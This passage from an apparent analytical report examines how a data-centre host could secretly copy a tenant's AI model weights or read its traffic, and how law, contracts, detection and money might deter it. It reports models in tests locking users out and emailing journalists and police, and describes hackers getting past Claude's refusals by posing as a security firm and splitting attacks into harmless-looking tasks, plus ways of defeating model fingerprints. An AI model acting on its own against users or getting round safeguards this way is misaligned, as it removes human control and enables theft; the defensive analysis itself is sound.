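### Whether the law protects someone who speaks up

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of "frontier developers", meaning companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed xAI as one of only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, so the act probably covers SpaceX now. The act does not cover a landlord that only runs data centres.

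Even at SpaceX, the California act is poorly suited to a theft of Claude. It counts theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" if it leads to injury or loss of property, but developers have to report only incidents involving their own models. Anthropic might therefore have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it, but SpaceX would not have to. The theft would not count as a catastrophic risk either, because that definition covers what a model might do, not how someone obtained it.

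The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, which go to officers and directors every quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. If Musk were accused, the other directors would still see the report, but he controls the votes that elect them.

California's older whistleblower law is more useful here because it protects employees who report any suspected crime to the authorities. But LawAI notes that it covers only people employed under Californian law and excludes contractors. State officials can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue.

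Technicians in Memphis would probably have to rely on Tennessee law for protection. It forbids employers to fire someone solely for refusing to take part in, or keep quiet about, illegal activity. The law fits their situation almost exactly, but it applies only if the refusal was the sole reason for the dismissal, so SpaceX could defend itself by giving another.

A 2016 federal law lets employees and contractors report a suspected crime by disclosing trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer. The company cannot sue them over the disclosure, but the law does not stop it from firing them. Because SpaceX is listed on the stock market, staff can also report suspected securities fraud to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million. A technician would need evidence that SpaceX had misled investors, perhaps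 by concealing a theft that endangered a third of its revenue.

Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a more suitable law in May 2025. His AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors and protect people who report security failures that could let someone steal AI technology. It apparently has not passed. For now, a SpaceX employee might have a reasonable case under existing laws but would need a lawyer to put it together, and a subcontractor's technician would have less protection.

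### Signs the tenant could look for

If nobody reports a theft, the tenant has to rely on records, many of which the host keeps. In Memphis, SpaceX presumably has the door logs, camera footage, delivery records and switch settings. If Anthropic rents bare metal, it has the logs from its own operating systems and from the service that manages its encryption keys. A tenant cannot safely rely on the host's account of what happened. When Congress asked Amazon about its use of sellers' data, the company cited its own records of employees' searches but refused to hand over its internal investigation.

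A tenant such as Anthropic can protect its logs by copying each entry to another site as soon as a server writes it. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting an entry later would leave a mismatch. The owner could cut the connection, but Anthropic would notice the gap in the logs.

Unexplained restarts are another warning, because an attacker may have to switch a server off to fit a device or change its firmware. But ordinary faults often interrupt servers too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, the roughly 325,000 GPUs listed in SpaceX's June prospectus would have about 150 interruptions a day. Anthropic could look for restarts that cluster in one rack or have no matching repair record, and have its own staff inspect those machines before any weights are loaded onto them.

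The tenant's software can also compare the memory modules, drives and cards in each server with an earlier inventory. This would reveal an extra card or a swapped drive. It could miss an interposer, because the genuine memory module attached to it would still report its usual serial number.

Decoys can catch someone who is looking around. Anthropic could leave a file that appears to contain an unreleased model on a server where no legitimate program would open it, and set an alarm to go off if the file is opened. It could also send invented conversations through Memphis alone, each containing a password that exists nowhere else. If anyone tried the password, Anthropic would know someone had read the traffic there. However, a device that reads memory directly would not trigger the file's alarm, and the invented conversations would expose only a spy who tried a password.

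Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending employees apparently identical emails, each with a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences. An owner could use the same method to find a whistleblower.

### Recognising the copy

Anthropic might miss the theft but recognise the stolen model later. In 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V. Chinese researchers showed that it could read characters on ancient bamboo strips and made the same mistakes as their own model, MiniCPM, which they had trained on unpublished images of the strips. The team withdrew Llama3-V, and two of its creators apologised. They had copied MiniCPM without credit, but didn't need to break in because its weights were public.

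A developer can make copies of its model identifiable by training it to give a secret answer to a secret prompt. Xu and colleagues tested this on 11 models in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) and found that the models still gave the secret answers after further training on ordinary data.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi and colleagues describe a method that needs no planted secret. A model tends to be slightly more likely to produce text from late in its training than text from earlier. The researchers therefore estimated how likely a suspect model was to produce various passages, and checked whether those likelihoods followed the order in which the original model was trained on them. They tested more than 40 retrained versions of models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the match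 was so strong that an unrelated model would produce it by chance no more than about once in 100 million attempts.

These results suggest that fingerprinting could expose a careless thief, but an owner would try to hide the copy. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues played a dishonest company running a stolen model and defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the model useful to customers. One weakness was that some of the secret prompts used to identify a stolen model look so unnatural that the company can detect them and change the model's answer.

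Comparing the weights themselves is more reliable. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues compared 21 openly published models in pairs and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. A second version of their test still worked when someone had rearranged the weights to disguise them or retrained individual layers from scratch. But Anthropic would need SpaceX's weights, which SpaceX would be unlikely to provide without a court order.

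Even when both models' weights can be compared, people may dispute whether one was copied from the other. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied copying Qwen. The report then prompted another anonymous writer, who claimed to work on Pangu, to accuse Huawei's team of copying. Outsiders could not tell whether the writer really worked there.

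If the owner used the copy only inside his company, Anthropic could not test its answers for signs of theft. Anthropic would then depend on the engineers who worked with the copy every day to report it.

### Whether AI agents could replace the people who refuse

AI agents are good at much of the specialist work in the table. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made only a few important decisions in each attack. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Models have become much better at hacking since then. A few people using agents could plausibly write altered firmware, sort through copied memory and get the weights running.

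Agents cannot fit an interposer or talk to a guard, so they reduce the total in the table by only about half. If five people each have a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 77%. Who is still needed matters at least as much as how many. The AI engineers, who would be hardest to deceive, are mostly no longer needed, but the technicians, who may not know what they are installing, still are.

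AI agents sometimes refuse orders too, or report them. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes responded to evidence of serious fraud by locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. The software developer Theo Browne built a similar test called SnitchBench, and found in July 2025 that Musk's Grok 4 reported wrongdoing more often than any other model he had tried. But these experiments gave the models obvious evidence of crimes and encouraged them to act boldly.

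The hackers in Anthropic's report got round Claude's refusals by posing as a security company and splitting each attack into harmless-looking tasks. A data centre's owner would have a more convincing story, because recovering data from the memory of his own faulty servers sounds like routine maintenance. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) also found that models carried out plainly dishonest instructions more often than people did.

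The owner would have good reason to avoid Claude for the job, since Anthropic might see the requests. He could use Grok or an openly published model and train it not to refuse. He could also delete the agents' records, whereas an engineer who took part could testify years later.

Anthropic can use agents as well. A person could not properly investigate 150 restarts every day, but an agent could check each one against repair records, key requests and the inventory of parts. The agent's conclusions would be only as reliable as those records, some of which SpaceX would still supply.

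## How far do contracts, law and money deter the owner?

Contracts and laws cannot physically stop an owner from opening a server. They can only penalise him afterwards, and fines may do little to deter someone who can pay any amount. In 2018 Musk paid $20 million to settle the SEC's charge that he had misled Tesla's investors in a Twitter post. When a user asked him about the post a few weeks later, he answered, "Worth it." But the settlement also made him give up Tesla's chairmanship for three years. Penalties that an owner cannot pay to avoid, including prison and court orders, matter most when he is very rich.

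### What a contract could do

The public summaries of SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic do not describe terms on confidentiality, audits or damages, so the best available guide is other hosts' terms. Amazon's standard cloud agreement promises that Amazon will not access or use customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law. Customers normally receive reports from outside auditors instead of inspecting the buildings themselves. A tenant paying billions of dollars a month could have negotiated much stronger terms, such as the right to send its own inspectors without warning. An announced annual audit would do little against an owner, who could pause a secret project until the auditors left.

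If SpaceX broke a confidentiality promise, Anthropic could sue for its losses. Amazon's standard terms cap damages at about what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. The same cap in SpaceX's agreements would be about $37 billion at the full monthly rate. Courts in California and New York also generally refuse to apply such caps to deliberate wrongdoing. But Anthropic could not write a ruinous penalty into the contract, because American courts enforce a damages amount set in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss.

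A court could also issue an injunction ordering SpaceX to stop using the copy and delete it. A federal injunction binds the company's officers and employees once they know about it, and a judge can jail those who disobey, so it would work on an owner who ignores fines. But nobody can be sure the last copy is gone. If SpaceX had already trained Grok on the copy's answers, the judge would also have to decide what to do about Grok. Deleting it would be severe, but there is a precedent. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, settled a case with the FTC by agreeing to delete the face-recognition algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

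Anthropic could also leave, probably at once if it could show a serious breach, but leaving would be expensive. Rolfes (2026, *Anthropic*) estimated in June that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. The monthly rent is now about two and a half times what it was then. If the cost of moving has risen in proportion, it would now be roughly $7 billion to $12 billion, assuming Anthropic could find the chips elsewhere.

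### What the law forbids

The table covers the main American laws and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The prison terms are the maximum for a first offence committed for profit.

| Law | What it forbids | Penalty | Who can bring a case | Is the owner liable in person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act, theft section | Taking a trade secret to benefit someone else, knowing this will harm its owner | 10 years; for a company, a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | Federal prosecutors | Yes |
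| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret by improper means | Compensation, plus up to twice as much again for malicious theft | The company that owns the secret | Yes |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Taking information from a computer without authorisation | 5 years; compensation | Federal prosecutors; anyone with losses of at least $5,000 | Yes |
| Wiretap Act | Intercepting messages as they travel | 5 years; typically $10,000 or more per victim | Federal prosecutors; people whose messages were intercepted | Yes |
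| Stored Communications Act | Getting at stored messages without authorisation | 5 years; at least $1,000 for a victim who wins | Federal prosecutors; the service and its users | Yes |
| GDPR | Using people's data without a lawful reason | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater | National regulators; people whose data it was | Rarely; the fines fall on companies |

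Federal law treats a person who orders a crime as if he had committed it himself, so an owner could not defend himself by saying that his technicians did the work. But prosecutors would have to prove that he gave the order, and he might have given it aloud to one trusted manager. Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a discouraging precedent. A German court convicted four former managers in 2025, but the trial of Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, had stopped because of his health.

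Trade-secret law fits the copying of weights best. The weights are valuable because competitors do not have them, and the law protects such information as long as its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. SpaceX might argue that Anthropic failed to do so by leaving readable weights on a competitor's machines. That argument would probably fail if the contract required confidentiality, since the measures don't have to be perfect. Encrypting the weights would still strengthen Anthropic's legal position as well as its security. Distillation is harder to challenge because civil trade-secret law expressly permits reverse engineering. A company that trained its own model on answers obtained through ordinary accounts may have broken a contract without stealing a trade secret.

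The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is hard to apply to a host because the host owns the computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. In a managed cloud service, the host's administrators already have wide access, so the owner could argue that they entered nothing off limits. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it rented bare-metal servers, because it would decide who may log in.

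#### Reading traffic

The Wiretap Act lets a communications provider's employees intercept messages when this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's property. A technician tracing a network fault could rely on this exception, but an owner collecting training data for Grok plausibly could not. Most courts apply the Act only to messages intercepted in transit, and it is unclear whether text in a server's memory counts.

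A federal appeals court considered a similar case in 2005. Bradford Councilman was an executive at a company that listed rare books and gave booksellers email accounts. Prosecutors accused him of having the company's software copy Amazon's messages to those booksellers so he could learn about a competitor's business. His lawyers argued that the messages were in storage when the software copied them, so the Wiretap Act did not cover them. The court let the prosecution proceed, ruling that the act still protects a message while a computer briefly stores it on its way to the recipient. That reasoning would help Anthropic's users, though courts have not settled how the act applies to conversations with chatbots.

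The Stored Communications Act has a much wider exception, which covers any access that the provider of the service authorises. Several courts have therefore let companies read messages stored on their own systems. SpaceX's protection under this exception would depend largely on whether a judge regarded SpaceX or Anthropic as the provider. With bare metal, the provider is probably Anthropic, which runs the service and would not have authorised SpaceX to read anything.

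If the owner read users' traffic, private lawsuits could cost him more than criminal fines. If he intercepted the messages of a million people and a court awarded each of them $10,000, he would owe $10 billion. Judges may award less, and users would first have to find out that someone had read their messages.

The GDPR protects information about people, so it covers traffic but not weights. A company that processes such data for another, called a processor, must follow the other's written instructions and submit to audits. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes responsible for that use itself. Anthropic would therefore have the right to audit how SpaceX handles European users' conversations, but only if SpaceX counts as a processor of that data. Anthropic does not include SpaceX on its list of subprocessors, which suggests that it may think SpaceX does not count as one.

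None of the fines would ruin SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had a $100 billion cash cushion and had raised another $25 billion from bonds. If revenue continued at the third quarter's rate for a year, the largest GDPR fine would be about $2.3 billion. The fine for stealing a trade secret could be greater, because the maximum is three times the secret's value, including the research costs the thief avoided. For a model that cost $10 billion to develop, the maximum would be $30 billion, which SpaceX could still pay.

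### How prosecutors proved a theft from Google

The most relevant recent conviction is of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023 (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. While still at Google, he became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

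In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and left the theft counts in place.

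In an earlier order, reported by Courthouse News, Chhabria ruled that prosecutors did not have to show that a foreign government had sponsored the theft or that Ding had handed over any secrets. But they still had to prove what Ding intended. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

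Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, though Business Today gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

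The surviving counts are the ones that would matter for a data centre's owner, because an American company that copied Claude for its own use would not be helping a foreign government. Prosecutors would need to prove only the copying and its commercial purpose. They proved both against Ding, but he had used Google's network, so Google had the records. If a data centre's owner were the suspect, its technicians would have used its own building and equipment, and the owner would hold most of the records.

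Anthropic could use a civil lawsuit to demand SpaceX's documents and question its staff under oath. Anthropic would first need enough evidence for a judge to find the accusation plausible. The owner might then be tempted to destroy the records, but doing so to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for the theft.

Prosecutors can also drop a case. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the Justice Department permanently ended its prosecution of the Pangang Group companies in the middle of the trial. It had accused them of stealing, for the Chinese government's benefit, DuPont's method for making a white pigment. The same department would decide whether to prosecute a theft of Claude, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is in open conflict with the federal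 government over military use of its models.

### What SpaceX would lose if Anthropic left

Anthropic reportedly accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue of $14.575 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculate this as about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month, and full-price rent will be nearly double that monthly figure. Yang writes in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* that SpaceX's next-largest customer accounted for 16.6% and may be several government agencies counted together.

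Stanciuc reports that the AI division made its first profit that quarter. Without Anthropic's payments it would probably have made a loss, because SpaceX would still have had to pay for the chips and buildings. Musk has also written that lenders have almost stopped funding companies that have no substantial revenue apart from AI data centres. SpaceX has revenue from its rockets and its Starlink internet service, but lenders would probably charge more to a host caught stealing from its largest tenant.

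Other tenants might leave too. Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, and any company that runs its own models on SpaceX's machines would have to assume that SpaceX would do the same to it. Amazon has more to lose, because its cloud business brings in more than $100 billion a year from customers who trust it with their data. SpaceX's rental business is less than a year old, so it has a smaller reputation to protect.

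### When the threat of lost rent is enough

An owner who cares only about money should leave the model alone if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance of being caught, L is what he would lose if caught, and G is what he would gain from the theft. This is the reasoning behind Habryka's argument with Hodak about Microsoft. Dividing G by L gives the chance of being caught above which theft stops being worthwhile.

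Nobody knows what a copy of Claude would be worth to SpaceX, so the table uses two invented values. The lower one, $5 billion, might suit a model already on sale. The higher one, $50 billion, is for an unreleased model far ahead of its competitors.

| What SpaceX would lose | Loss | Chance of being caught that deters a $5 billion theft | Chance that deters a $50 billion theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days of Anthropic's fees | $9.3 billion | 54% | Even certainty is not enough |
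| 90 days of Anthropic's and Google's fees | $12.1 billion | 41% | Even certainty is not enough |
| Anthropic's full contract, if SpaceX re-lets the machines at 80% of the price | $24.1 billion | 21% | Even certainty is not enough |
| Anthropic's full contract, if the machines stand idle | $120.5 billion | 4% | 41% |
| 11% of SpaceX's value, if the company is worth $2 trillion | $220 billion | 2% | 23% |

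The first and fourth rows differ so much because of the notice period. If Anthropic were bound until 2029 unless SpaceX broke the contract, an honest owner could count on the full $120.5 billion, and a theft would put all of it at risk. But Anthropic may leave for any reason once the initial fixed periods end. The owner can then count on only 90 days of fees, or about $9.3 billion, so he has much less to lose by stealing. For now he can count on somewhat more, about $12 billion to $18 billion from early December, because the earliest exits are in April and May.

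This deterrent is weakest after Anthropic has given notice, because the owner has less rent left to collect each day. With ten days left, the remaining rent would be only about $1 billion, yet the weights might still be on the machines. Game theorists recognise this problem in the last round of any repeated deal, when neither side can punish the other by refusing to deal again. A tenant can reduce the risk by removing its best models first.

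SpaceX could also limit its losses by finding another tenant, which its lawyers told the SEC it could easily do. If that is true, SpaceX has less to fear from losing Anthropic, though new customers might demand a discount from a host that had just stolen from a tenant.

One advantage of short notice as a deterrent is that Anthropic can leave without proving anything. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a company suing for damages must show that its account is more likely true than not. A suspicious pattern of restarts might meet neither standard and still persuade Anthropic to move. Losing the rent is therefore more likely than a prison sentence, though easier for SpaceX to bear.

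The fall in share value is the hardest loss to estimate. The 11% in the table is how far SpaceX's shares fell after its first quarterly results as a listed company, even though revenue had nearly doubled, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. A theft could cause a larger fall. Volkswagen lost about a third of its market value in two days when its emissions fraud became public. The $2 trillion valuation is deliberately low, since the price of Cursor implied a value nearer $3 trillion in June. Adding the share losses to the lost rent would count the rent twice, because the lower share price would already reflect it.

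An owner with a large stake in the company would personally bear part of these losses. If he held 40% of a $2 trillion company, an 11% fall in its share price would cost him $88 billion. A hired chief executive could lose his job and bonus, but not that much money.

### An owner who wants something other than money

The calculation assumes that the owner would give up the model for enough money. Musk has sometimes put other aims ahead of money. In April 2022, while trying to buy Twitter for about $44 billion, he told an audience, "I don't care about the economics at all," and said that a trusted public platform was extremely important to the future of civilisation. In November 2023, after large advertisers left the platform over one of his posts, he accused them of trying to blackmail him with money and told them, in obscene terms, to go away.

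In both cases he accepted large losses for something he valued more, though neither involved a crime. His recent instruction to staff to concentrate on revenue per GPU suggests that he would be less willing to accept such losses now. An owner's priorities may also change if he comes to believe that a competitor's AI is dangerous, or that whoever builds the most capable AI will shape the future. He could then put no sensible price on G, and might accept even the loss of SpaceX's entire rental business.

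Prison would still matter to the owner, because he could not run his companies or pursue his aims from a cell. An injunction that took away the copied model would matter too. But both depend on evidence and on officials willing to act on it.

### Spreading the model over several hosts

Anthropic can depend less on any one owner by using many hosts. Its prospectus lists commitments of at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, as well as deals with the smaller computing companies Nscale and Lambda (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, also lists a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion and a 20-year lease at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, where the capacity will arrive in 2027 and 2028.

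The more capacity Anthropic has elsewhere, the more believable its threat to leave a host. If it divided its work equally among six hosts, it would lose about 17% of its capacity by leaving one. With two hosts, it would lose half, and might tolerate much suspicious behaviour to avoid that. But spare capacity is expensive, and Anthropic owes much of the money in these commitments whether or not it uses the machines.

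Each additional host that runs a model is another place from which someone could steal it. If each host had an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n hosts, or about 2% for two hosts and 6% for six. In practice, the risk differs between hosts. Nscale and Lambda have no frontier models of their own to improve, so their owners have less reason to steal one, but outsiders may find these companies easier to break into than Amazon. A theft is also harder to trace when several hosts run the same model, because each can blame the others unless the tenant has marked its copies.

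A tenant could get much of the benefit of using several hosts, with less risk of theft, by running its strongest model at only two of them. That would be enough to keep the service going if one host cut it off. The other hosts could run older or smaller models, which are less worth stealing. But the two hosts running the strongest model could then charge more for their machines, because the tenant would have fewer alternatives.

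## What could allies in government add, and what limits them?

An owner's allies in government could decline to prosecute him, put pressure on the tenant, or use the state's legal powers to gain access to the model and its traffic.

### Declining to prosecute

Not enforcing the law is the easiest help for officials to give, because they only have to do nothing. In February 2025, while Musk was working in the White House, the Justice Department dropped a lawsuit that accused SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX had denied the accusation, and there is no public evidence that Musk asked for the case to be dropped. His position did not protect him from every agency, as the SEC continued its lawsuit over his late disclosure of the Twitter shares he bought in 2022.

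Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges. If someone copied a model in December 2026 and the current administration ignored it, the next one would take office in January 2029 with almost three years left to act. A presidential pardon would rule out federal charges, but states could still prosecute under their own laws, and Anthropic could sue for theft of trade secrets whatever the Justice Department decided.

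### What the law lets the state demand

The broadest power over communications is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies order American companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. A court had ruled that the law did not cover one company, which the New York Times reported was a data centre operator. Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the law to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government could now make a cleaner or guard plug a USB drive into a server. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording narrowly.

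SpaceX almost certainly fits the wider definition, so an agency could send its order to the host instead of to Anthropic. But the order must target the communications of foreigners abroad. Model weights are not communications, so Section 702 gives no obvious basis for demanding them. It is also unclear whether an agency could make a host break into a server that the tenant controls.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after attempts at a short extension failed in both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). But McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a court approves the collection for a year at a time, and that companies must keep complying until the approval runs out. The court's recent approvals came in March or April, so the current one probably lasts until spring 2027. A host that received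 an order today would probably still have to obey it.

Secrecy orders often accompany such demands. A court can bar a company from telling a customer that investigators have asked for their data. The FBI can attach a similar ban to a national security letter, which demands subscriber records without a judge's approval. Under a different law, the government can stop an inventor from disclosing what is in a patent application.

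The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law that officials have threatened to use against Anthropic. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Its regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic sells the use of Claude but not the model's weights. The act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

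| Power | What the state can demand | Could a private owner end up with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702 order | Messages of foreigners abroad | Not lawfully; they go to intelligence agencies, which must limit sharing |
| Search warrant | Particular stored messages, as evidence of a crime | Not lawfully, except as evidence in court |
| National security letter | Subscriber records, not messages | Not lawfully |
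| Defense Production Act order | Priority supply of a product or service | A defence contractor could get priority service, but probably not weights |
| Defense Production Act inquiry | Business information | Normally confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy harms national defence |

The last row comes closest to a lawful way for the state to pass a model to an owner, though a court would probably be reluctant to treat a whole AI model as business information. A separate law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose company trade secrets learned through their work, but the maximum sentence is only a year.

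A lawful order could still help a dishonest owner indirectly. To comply, the host's engineers might have to build a way to read traffic, which he could later use for himself. The order's secrecy would also give him a cover story. A technician who would refuse to tap Anthropic's servers to benefit Grok might agree if a manager said it was classified government work, and would have no easy way to check.

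The government has also had Claude on its own systems. According to a federal court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gives its government models to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and then cannot alter them, shut them down or see the prompts. An official who wanted the weights might find those copies easier to reach than the ones in Memphis, though nothing public suggests that anyone has tried.

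### How Washington put pressure on Anthropic

The order, by Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco, is the fullest public account of how the quarrel began. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions, which banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

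Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would cut it off from the government and its partners and declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

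Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month handover. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Hegseth's announcement matters most for a company that rents its computers. Anthropic's main hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all sell to the military, so a literal reading of the announcement would have forced them to drop Anthropic. A government can therefore threaten a company's supply of rented computing without touching a data centre. The Pentagon's formal notice in early March was narrower, and excluded Anthropic from supplying certain military systems, directly or through other contractors.

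The notice was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two days later, he emailed Amodei a draft contract and said "we are very close here".

#### The Commerce Department's order

In June the pressure came from another department, Commerce. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that the department barred foreign nationals from using two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both offline on 12 June.

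Amazon, one of Anthropic's hosts, reportedly prompted this. According to press reports that Roytburg summarises, its researchers found that they could get Fable to reveal software flaws by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Some reports suggest that it told Anthropic first. Anthropic called the problem minor and said competing models could do the same, and dozens of security executives signed a letter that largely agreed.

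Amazon has a stake in Anthropic's success, so it may simply have been worried about a dangerous model. But it also competes with Anthropic, and within days of its report a government order took Anthropic's best products off the market. An owner with political connections could do something similar on purpose, without breaking a contract or opening a server. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

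#### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can be a risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
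| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside, and wider bans blocked | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and to a hearing before punishment. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

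The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant well but ruled that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic cannot alter the copies of Claude already in use, but it shapes each new version through training, and the majority reasoned that the military cannot keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its own terms.

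The majority's reading gives officials considerable power over any AI company that supplies the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues the opposing side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk.

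The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. One designation stands until the court rules. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Nationalisation would give the state the weights, but a president would probably need a new law to do it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

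#### Whether Musk took part

Lin's account of the negotiations and the decision features Trump, Hegseth and Michael, but does not mention Musk. Musk was a critic of Anthropic at the time and stood to gain. In the same month, his company xAI reportedly agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose, the condition that Anthropic refused. This shows only that he had a motive. The Pentagon had its own reason to act, and OpenAI also announced a deal with it within hours of its break with Anthropic.

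His interests changed in May, when SpaceX began renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX is also a military contractor, so it would now lose its biggest customer under an order like Hegseth's. In the Pentagon dispute, officials wanted to use Claude on their own terms. They did not ask for its weights or anyone else's conversations.

### When Musk's team entered federal databases

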